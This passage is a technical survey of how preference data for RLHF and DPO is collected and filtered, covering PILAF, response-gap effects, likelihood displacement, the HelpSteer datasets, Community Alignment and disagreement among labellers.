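PILAF had the highest reward and the best overall objective in both tests. In the batched test, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, which Feng and colleagues count as an equal saving in labels. In the continuous test, its reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling, and it improved the objective mainly by keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

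These results are for the tuned model, but the simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the derivation assumes. Human choices may fit it less well. The reported scores have no error ranges, and the same reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the tuned model. Feng and colleagues call for tests with real labellers.

### How far apart the two responses should be

*PILAF* shows that, under Bradley-Terry, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times a measure of how differently the two responses affect the model's parameters, where $p$ is the probability that people choose the first response. If people split evenly, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and if they split 95 to 5, it is about 0.05. The ideal pair therefore contains two responses of similar quality that differ in substance, such as a short, clear answer and a longer one with a useful example.

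Best-of-N theory favours pairs with wide gaps because it assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. Such a judge's label for a close pair is as predictable as any other, so close pairs carry no extra information.

He and colleagues measured how the score gap affects models tuned with DPO. They used the same AI judge and 0-to-9 scale as in their test of mixtures, and built datasets of equal size from pairs with different gaps. Tuning on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave average benchmark scores 1.29 points higher than tuning on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than tuning on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, the advantage was 11.8 points over the wide gaps but only 0.2 over a gap of 1.

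They suggest that a gap of 1 is often noise and that a wide gap makes the task too easy. If one response is coherent and the other is gibberish, the model can learn to tell them apart without learning what makes an answer good.

The gap mattered less once the researchers improved other parts of the data. In a series of 14,000-pair datasets, changing how the judge scored responses raised the average from 40.37 to 42.15. Adding the rule about gaps then raised it by only 0.45, and requiring high scores for chosen responses added 1.36.

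Models also did better when trained on prompts where several models' responses had similar scores. This is compatible with a gap of 2 or 3, since scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6 have low variance but still include pairs 2 points apart.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also advises against choosing extreme samples. It sorted each prompt's responses into seven groups by reward-model score, tested all 21 pairings of the groups with DPO, and concluded that the rejected response should score about two standard deviations below the average.

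Pairing the best response with the worst passes this point as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 8 responses is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 32 is 2.1 below, and the worst of 128 is 2.6 below. A team that draws more samples and always rejects the worst would therefore train on increasingly poor rejected responses. Pukdee and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairing helped reward models on small datasets, so a pairing that suits a reward model may be too extreme for DPO.

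Both DPO studies measured the gap with automatic scores, which don't translate directly into human preference strength. A labeller's "significantly better" might correspond to 2 points on the AI judge's scale or to 5. Meta's decision to keep only the two strongest grades for Llama 3 therefore isn't evidence for or against the studies' results.

### When the two responses are nearly the same

DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, and this known weakness is worse when the two are very similar. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that the lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning.

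In one experiment, models were trained on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

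The cause is how a language model scores its next token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, has another list for every possible token, and scores each token by how well its list matches the text's list. DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their lists share cancels out, and the remaining direction may be largely unrelated to the chosen answer.

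In an invented example, each answer is represented by two numbers. The chosen answer is (1, 0) and the rejected one is (1, 1), so the chosen answer minus the rejected one is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). Training moves the representation three units in that direction.

| Answer | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0 | 85% | 30% |
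| Never (rejected) | (1, 1) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes (not compared) | (−1, −1) | +3 | 10% | 70% |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now about 340 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

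where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the chosen and the rejected response. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the CHES score of the group, the more the chosen responses lost probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other didn't predict the loss.

The most worrying result comes from a test that followed the basic protocol closely, but with an AI judge in place of the human labeller. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, which already refused most unsafe requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. The judge preferred refusals to answers, and a reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO was meant only to teach refusal, but it cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts from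 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, as Meta did for Llama 3, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on a more varied set of responses from other models, labelled by people, didn't cause the problem.

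Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, presumably because the probability taken from the chosen response usually goes to others about as good. The danger is greatest when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer and the alternative is much worse.

Later work has also tried to fix the problem by changing the loss. Sun's penalty on the reference model's most likely response controls one place where the lost probability can go, but it doesn't reduce the number of near-identical pairs that people have to label. A team could reduce that number by computing each pair's CHES score under both possible labels before labelling, and skipping the pair if both scores are high.

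## HelpSteer: scores, preferences and written reasons for the same responses

Most preference datasets record only one kind of feedback from labellers, so it is hard to tell whether another kind would have trained a better model. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, labellers scored each of two responses separately, chose between them and wrote down their reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on each kind of feedback and compared them.

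### Three answers from each labeller

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Scale AI sent each pair of responses to three to five contractors, who worked independently. Each contractor first scored both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better") and wrote a reason for their choice. The scale had no zero, so contractors could not record a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid if they were too bad for a winner to matter.

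NVIDIA ruled out ties because it wanted labellers to look harder for small differences. In its guidelines, it asked them to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to pick the shorter response if everything else was equal, so a label of "slightly better" may mean only that the response was shorter. Some labellers wrote in their reasons that the two responses were equal, even though they had to choose one.

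The final preference correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, labellers still consistently favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contain detail that a five-point scale misses. The correlation might have been lower if different people had given the scores and the choices, because someone who has just scored one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to choose the second.

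### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA turned the labels for each pair into one preference in four steps.

1. Keep the three labels that are most similar.
2. Drop the pair if these three span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs and left 9,125.
3. Average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is 0. This removed another 22% and left 7,118.

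Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. The first two steps raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878.

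The filtering rule itself causes much of this increase. If three labellers guessed at random on every pair, the first two steps would keep 28% of their pairs, and kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. The kappa before filtering, 0.489, is therefore the one that shows how well NVIDIA's labellers agreed, and it is far higher than guessing would give.

The second step never removes a pair that has five labels, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and labels that favour the same response are at most two points apart. Suppose two labellers think Response 1 is much better and three think Response 2 is better, giving labels of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2. The rule keeps only the three 2s, so the pair appears unanimous in the dataset.

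Such splits may be common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, labellers' scores favoured different responses and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. That is over twice the share that NVIDIA dropped for wide disagreement, though the 24% comes from scores rather than choices between responses. Some of these splits are probably mistakes and others may reflect different values, but the filter treats both as noise.

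The last step drops pairs whose labels average to 0. Three labels that passed the second step can do this only if all are slight preferences and they point in different directions, such as −1, −1 and 1. These pairs are largely near-ties, which labellers couldn't record because they had to choose one response. With only one labeller per pair, each would have entered the dataset as an ordinary preference.

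Filtering raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons with known answers, to 93.7%. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered this to 92.7%, and averaging all the labels instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%. These differences are small, and the researchers also used RewardBench to choose learning rates and versions of the model. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark changed the score by 0.4 points. RewardBench also has one right answer per pair, so it can't measure any benefit from knowing where people disagree.

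### Which answers trained the best reward model

The researchers started every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The models trained on scores learned to predict those scores directly, without the Bradley-Terry model.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring preference strength | 91.5 |
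| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Choices with written reasons | 88.1 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Preference strength helped only as a weight. The margin was the one Meta had tried for Llama 2, in its larger version. The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary one by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

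$$\mathcal{L} = -\,m \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Weighting the loss this way has the same effect as including a strongly preferred pair three times. Unlike a margin, it doesn't require a wider gap between the scores, but it lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones. Suppose that on similar pairs, 60% of labels slightly favour the short answer and 40% strongly favour the long one. Ordinary training would give short answers the higher score. The weighted loss counts 0.6 × 1 for the short answers and 0.4 × 3 for the long ones, so the long ones score higher, as if people had chosen them two thirds of the time.

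Helpfulness scores and weighted choices did about equally well, and training on scores first and then choices did better than either alone. Replacing the direct choices in the second stage with choices derived from the scores gave 92.9, no better than the scores alone, so the direct choices must have added something. Training on choices first and then scores gave only 92.2, perhaps because a model trained on choices produces scores between about −35 and 5 and must then learn to predict scores from 0 to 4.

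The paper's headline figure of 94.1 comes from one more step, which used no new labels and moved the best model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

One model was trained on the written reasons to read both responses and give a reason, then a verdict. It scored below the 90.0 of a model trained in the same format to give only the verdict. This is a weak test of written reasons in general, because NVIDIA had given labellers little guidance on how to write them, about half of the sentences that stated a preference did not include "because", and the dataset was small.

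According to an AI classifier, 77.5% of the labellers' written reasons discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% mentioned qualities such as friendliness, and 1.4% mentioned agreeing with the user or matching the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept labellers focused on substance. But people can report only the influences they notice, and those who know the guidelines are likely to give reasons that fit them. Flattery may therefore have affected more choices than labellers reported.

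### Reading the 85.0 on Arena-Hard

The best-known model tuned with this reward model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, which uses an older GPT-4 as its baseline.

| Training | Arena-Hard | Average response length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO on scores converted to choices | 47.7 | 1,609 |
| DPO on direct choices | 52.8 | 1,502 |
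| PPO with the best reward model | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE with the same reward model | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE raised the score from 55.7 to 85.0, while PPO reached only 58.6 with the same reward model and prompts. Most of the gain therefore depends on the training algorithm, and citing the 85.0 alone would overstate the dataset's contribution. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning method. In NVIDIA's version, the model being trained generates four responses to each prompt, and the reward for each is compared with the average of the other three. PPO instead trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and the researchers suspect that errors in this estimate limited its gain.

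The REINFORCE model's responses were also 27% longer than the starting model's. Length can't explain the whole gain, because the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.1 to 57.6. Both benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, so neither measures how much people would prefer the tuned model.

The experiments provide less evidence about which answer format makes a better policy. Direct choices beat converted scores under DPO, though neither improved on the starting model's Arena-Hard score. The researchers did not run the natural comparison, REINFORCE with a reward model trained on the same scores alone.

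### Specialist labellers in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the forced choice and the filter but gathered 40,476 pairs, more than four times the 9,125 that the earlier dataset had before ties were removed. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and over 6,400 people labelled the responses. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and prompts in 13 languages other than English to fluent speakers. Labellers could search the web but could not use AI tools.

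RewardBench had become too easy, so the researchers used two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They trained all four of these reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Labels used for training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 69.4 |

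The published record scores, 82.4 and 73.7, come from two different reward models, each trained on part of the data. Training on all the data gave barely better results than training on the older, much smaller dataset.

Models trained on different parts of the dataset seem to differ in how much response length affects their judgements. On RM-Bench, making the wrong response longer than the right one cut the accuracy of the model trained on general, science and code labels from 84.6% to 59.8%. The accuracy of the model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Scale AI's labellers, who handled everything except the multilingual part, often marked one response as clearly better, while Translated's labellers, who handled that part, more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their labellers differently, or that the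 multilingual prompts were easier. Company, language and prompt source partly changed together, so the data can't separate these explanations.

The labelling instructions visibly affected results on code. NVIDIA told programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these programmers' labels scored just 65.5% and 54.8% on the code sections of the two benchmarks, where only correctness counts. The labels may still be useful for everyday programming, which those sections don't measure.

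The researchers then used a version of REINFORCE to tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before this tuning. The reward model trained on general, science and code labels raised the score to 87.0. The best reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference raised it to 80.7, so only about 6 points of the 25-point gain are an improvement over the previous project. The labels may not account for all 6 points, because the two reward models started from different versions of Llama and the policies were trained on different prompts.

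Reward-model accuracy again predicted the tuned model's quality poorly. The reward model trained on other languages had the highest RM-Bench score but raised the policy's Arena-Hard score only to 69.8. That policy was trained on multilingual prompts, which may partly explain the result. The older reward model had scored 94.1 on RewardBench but only 48% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. The policy trained with it was still much better.

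Written reasoning was more successful this time. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models that write a critique before giving a score, and the best of these reached 84.2 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench. These models developed their own critiques instead of imitating the labellers' reasons. They also started from a different model that was already trained to reason, and they need over 100 times as much computation per judgement.

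### When scores and choices conflict

Scores and choices don't always match as closely as they do in HelpSteer2. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for responses from a small model, Alpaca 7B, and separately collected comparisons of the same responses, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons.

Most of these conflicts are mild. In 45% of the comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats gave opposite winners in only 14%. Labellers also disagree when they use the same format. A fourth labeller's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format altered the answer about as much as changing the labeller.

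The evaluation format can still decide which training data looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained separate reward models on GPT-3.5's scores and choices, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with another model's responses, training on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses separately, choices improved it by 4.3 points and scores by 5.0. NVIDIA's DPO results fit this pattern. Direct choices beat converted scores by 5.1 points on Arena-Hard and 7.8 on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares responses. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each response out of 10, direct choices led by only 8.66 to 8.61.

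The clearest comparison of agreement between annotators when they score items and when they compare them comes from a study of images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same experts to score Chinese paintings and to compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The experts made many more comparisons than scores, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. It is unknown whether the gap is similar for text. According to Lambert, developers commonly train language models on relative choices and keep any scores as supplementary information.

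Whether to allow ties is less settled. Annotators in the Alpaca study called a tie in 31% of their comparisons, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss can't use those pairs. NVIDIA forbade ties and still dropped 22% of its remaining pairs as near-ties. Forcing a choice therefore saves fewer labels than it seems to, at least for a team that collects several labels per pair. A team with one label per pair keeps every pair, including those where the choice was close to random. None of these projects tested the effect directly by having the same people label the same pairs with and without a tie option.

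### Estimating preference strength from other signals

Rating how much better one response is than another takes extra effort, and people may not do it well. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers preference strength from other signals, such as how many labellers agreed or how quickly a labeller chose, since people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better.

Some labellers are always quick, so the method doesn't compare one person's times with another's. It sorts comparisons by the signal within a group, such as all those by one labeller, and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses, from the strongest preference to the weakest, the probability of the order is

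$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model applied to comparisons instead of responses. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. It is always ranked last, which pushes the real gaps above zero. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose a labeller makes one choice in 4 seconds and another in 20. If the reward model gives the quick choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.78. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.93. The ordinary loss would be 0.60 in both cases because it does not depend on the labelling time.

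In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref, a public dataset with four human labels per comparison, did not help. MultiPref's labellers also rated individual qualities and explained their choices, and this extra work may have hidden the link between response time and preference strength.

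Using labellers' own ratings of how strong their preference was ("slightly" or "clearly" better) raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over ordinary training, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between the four labellers instead raised it by 3.0 points, and the reward model matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But measuring agreement requires several labels per comparison, so a team that normally buys only one may not save money.

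Kaufmann and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of a weak preference, whereas NVIDIA's filter removes the dissenting labels or the whole pair. They discard ties, although they note that ties could be evidence of small differences. They didn't tune a language model with their reward models, so the 3-point gain has so far been shown only in reward-model accuracy.

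## Community Alignment: making the responses differ for a varied public

NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer2 treated most disagreement between labellers as noise. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that many real differences between people never reach the labels because the responses shown are too alike. For example, some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, no labeller can choose a religious one. The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this with a survey of 15,000 people, then built Community Alignment, a public preference dataset with deliberately varied responses.

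### What one score learns from a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer brief answers, 40% always prefer detailed ones, and the answers are otherwise equally good. When a pair contains one of each, the brief answer wins 60% of the pooled labels. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. It would learn the same gap if every labeller instead picked the brief answer 60% of the time.

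Tuning then widens the majority's lead. If the reference model writes both styles equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a brief answer by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, about 58, and is brief 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it would be brief 60% of the time. But because its answers don't depend on who is asking, it would match the user's taste only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with 60% if it were always brief. Doing better than that requires information about the user, which the pooled labels don't include.

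If both samples are always brief, even the 60–40 split disappears from the data. Adding a constant to the scores of all detailed answers would not change the score gap in any training pair, so it would not change the loss. The reward model could therefore score detailed answers far too high or far too low. The developers also couldn't tell from the labels whether the model's usual style suits the majority or the minority.

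The pooled score can be less intuitive when there are more than two kinds of response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry score ranks responses by the average share of choices each wins against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose the model also writes some very long answers. The 60% rank brief first, detailed second and very long last, while the 40% rank detailed first, very long second and brief last.

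| Style | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The detailed answer now has the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer the brief one. More varied responses reveal more about what people want, but they can also change which response scores highest.

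The count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from richer families. Most users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so tuning makes the chatbot give less of that information. The students who need the grant lose much more from this than the majority gains.

In practice, reward models may not learn that labellers were closely split. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the difference in reward Bradley-Terry models assign to two responses is about as large when labellers disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models are trained on every individual label rather than just the majority's choice.

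### How alike the responses are

To measure how much people differ, Zhang and colleagues used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

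The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked one of four responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position. For about 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel scales.

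The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. People's choices varied widely within every country but little between countries. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. By the paper's measure, the models' range covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. It leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which people did 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. This leaves a typical American with only about three choices on each of the two scales. Even if people picked at random among the three remaining responses, their averages would typically fall about 0.24 from the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average covers all the relevant prompts, so it varies far less by chance.

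The sets of four responses are better evidence. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four independent samples contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% per set would mean about 4% per response. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording can still express the same values.

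### Writing the responses together

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. Instead of drawing four separate samples, they prompt one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so the earlier responses influence the later ones.

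For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that slowing down for a conversation was valuable in itself.

Generating the responses together raised the share of sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentions neither. An independently sampled response has a 4% chance of being traditional, so independent sampling would need about 22 responses per prompt to reach 60%, far too many for a labeller to read.

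Prompting for diverse values departs from the basic protocol even when the reference model writes every response. Users don't normally ask for diverse values, so the model may rarely give such answers in ordinary use. This mismatch between the collected responses and the model's usual ones can make DPO less effective. Zhang and colleagues reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for borrowed datasets.

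### What tuning learned from each kind of set

The experiment used 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of candidates for these prompts: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, responses that Llama generated jointly, and PRISM's original responses from the 21 models.

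The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate a labeller who always favours one value, such as tradition. They tuned models on its choices, then used the same GPT-4o judge to compare each tuned model's responses with the original model's. The table gives the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, written together |
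|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than having one model write the responses together. The pattern was the same with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where responses written together had win rates of 64% to 87%.

Using one judge for both labelling and evaluation is reasonable because the question is whether tuning can recover a known preference from each set of candidates. The judge's mistakes affect all three sets. But the test favours the method, since the sampling prompt is designed to produce responses with diverse values and the judge assesses responses by their values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have stronger evidence that independent samples fail than that their remedy is generally useful, and it might help less with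 preferences about humour or technical detail, for example.

Responses written together also didn't always do better. When the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the 8B model, these responses gave a win rate of 43% for survival values, compared with 49% for PRISM's original responses.

The sampling prompt can also have side effects. When the 8B model's prompt included ten examples of secular-rational choices from sets of responses written together, the model began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later wrote "As a critical thinker". For the dataset itself, the researchers told Llama to avoid openings that announce a point of view.

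### The dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid labellers in the same five countries as the survey. About 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at every turn a labeller chose among four responses. At the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B generated three of the responses together, and the fourth was its default answer. At later turns, it generated all four together.

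The labellers first judged responses to prepared prompts and then started their own conversations. They were told to follow their personal opinions and ignore what the company might value. OpenAI and NVIDIA had instead given labellers an order of priorities, which should reduce disagreement but also hides differences in what people want.

At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with such overlap, although HelpSteer2 and MultiPref had also collected several labels per comparison. Labellers explained 44% of their choices, and half of the labellers made at least 67 choices. Researchers can use the data to study how people disagree on one prompt and whether one person's choices follow a pattern.

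The labellers are still not a representative sample. All of them needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English. Men made up 69% of the labellers in India. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers made subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total, but could not balance them by education.

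The paper does not test a model tuned on these human choices. All its tuning results come from the GPT-4o judge, so we don't know how much the new sampling method improves a model for real users.

### How much the choice of labellers matters

PRISM had already tried to include a wider public. Its participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from Britain and the United States meant to match the census. Participants chose their own topics and rated responses from up to four models by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the highest-rated model, rating two of its responses at each turn. Kirk and colleagues found that these two responses were more alike than the first ones and received closer scores.

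The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa than it did overall. Random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the times it appeared. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a group of 100 Americans choose one model for the whole population. When the group was all white, the result was slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white.

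Only one person rated each PRISM conversation, so the dataset can't be used to compare how two people judge the same responses. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, its authors and hired experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparisons.

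Ordinary noise could produce reversals at this rate. Suppose all four labellers come from one group and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time. When both pairs of labellers are unanimous, they will name opposite winners in 11% of cases. In Jha's data, the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons. A useful control would put one crowdworker and one expert in each pair and count the reversals again, but Jha doesn't report one.

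Despite the disagreement, both groups' labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. OpenAI's held-out InstructGPT labellers had likewise given about the same overall win rate as the training labellers. But Jha warns against relying on a small leaderboard. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, enough to swap two models with similar win rates. If more models were spread evenly over the same range, at least one would probably change rank.

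| Models on the leaderboard | Chance that switching groups moves at least one |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These win rates are better evidence of a real difference between the groups than the reversals are. By a rough estimate, random label changes would move a win rate by only about 1 point if every model appeared equally often. Reward models also average over many labels, so a consistent difference between groups should affect them more than random disagreement does. Jha expects an effect on reward models but did not train any.

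Some evidence suggests that such differences affect tuned models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) draws on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

### Telling taste from error

Much of the disagreement among annotators may have nothing to do with values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience from disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes. Better instructions and checks can remove the second kind, and keeping it for the sake of diversity would only leave errors in the dataset.

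*Diverging Preferences* attributes most disagreement between annotators to taste or unclear prompts. Its researchers read samples of the pairs annotators disagreed on and noted possible causes, often more than one per pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

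But the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6). Also, even when two responses visibly differed in length, the labellers may have disagreed for another reason, such as one of them missing a mistake.

Having each person judge the same pair twice is a more direct test for differences in taste, which show up when people agree with themselves more often than they agree with each other. In the 60–40 example, two different people agree 52% of the time. If the split reflects fixed tastes, each person will make the same choice both times. If everyone instead has a 60% chance of picking the brief answer each time, people will also agree with themselves only 52% of the time.

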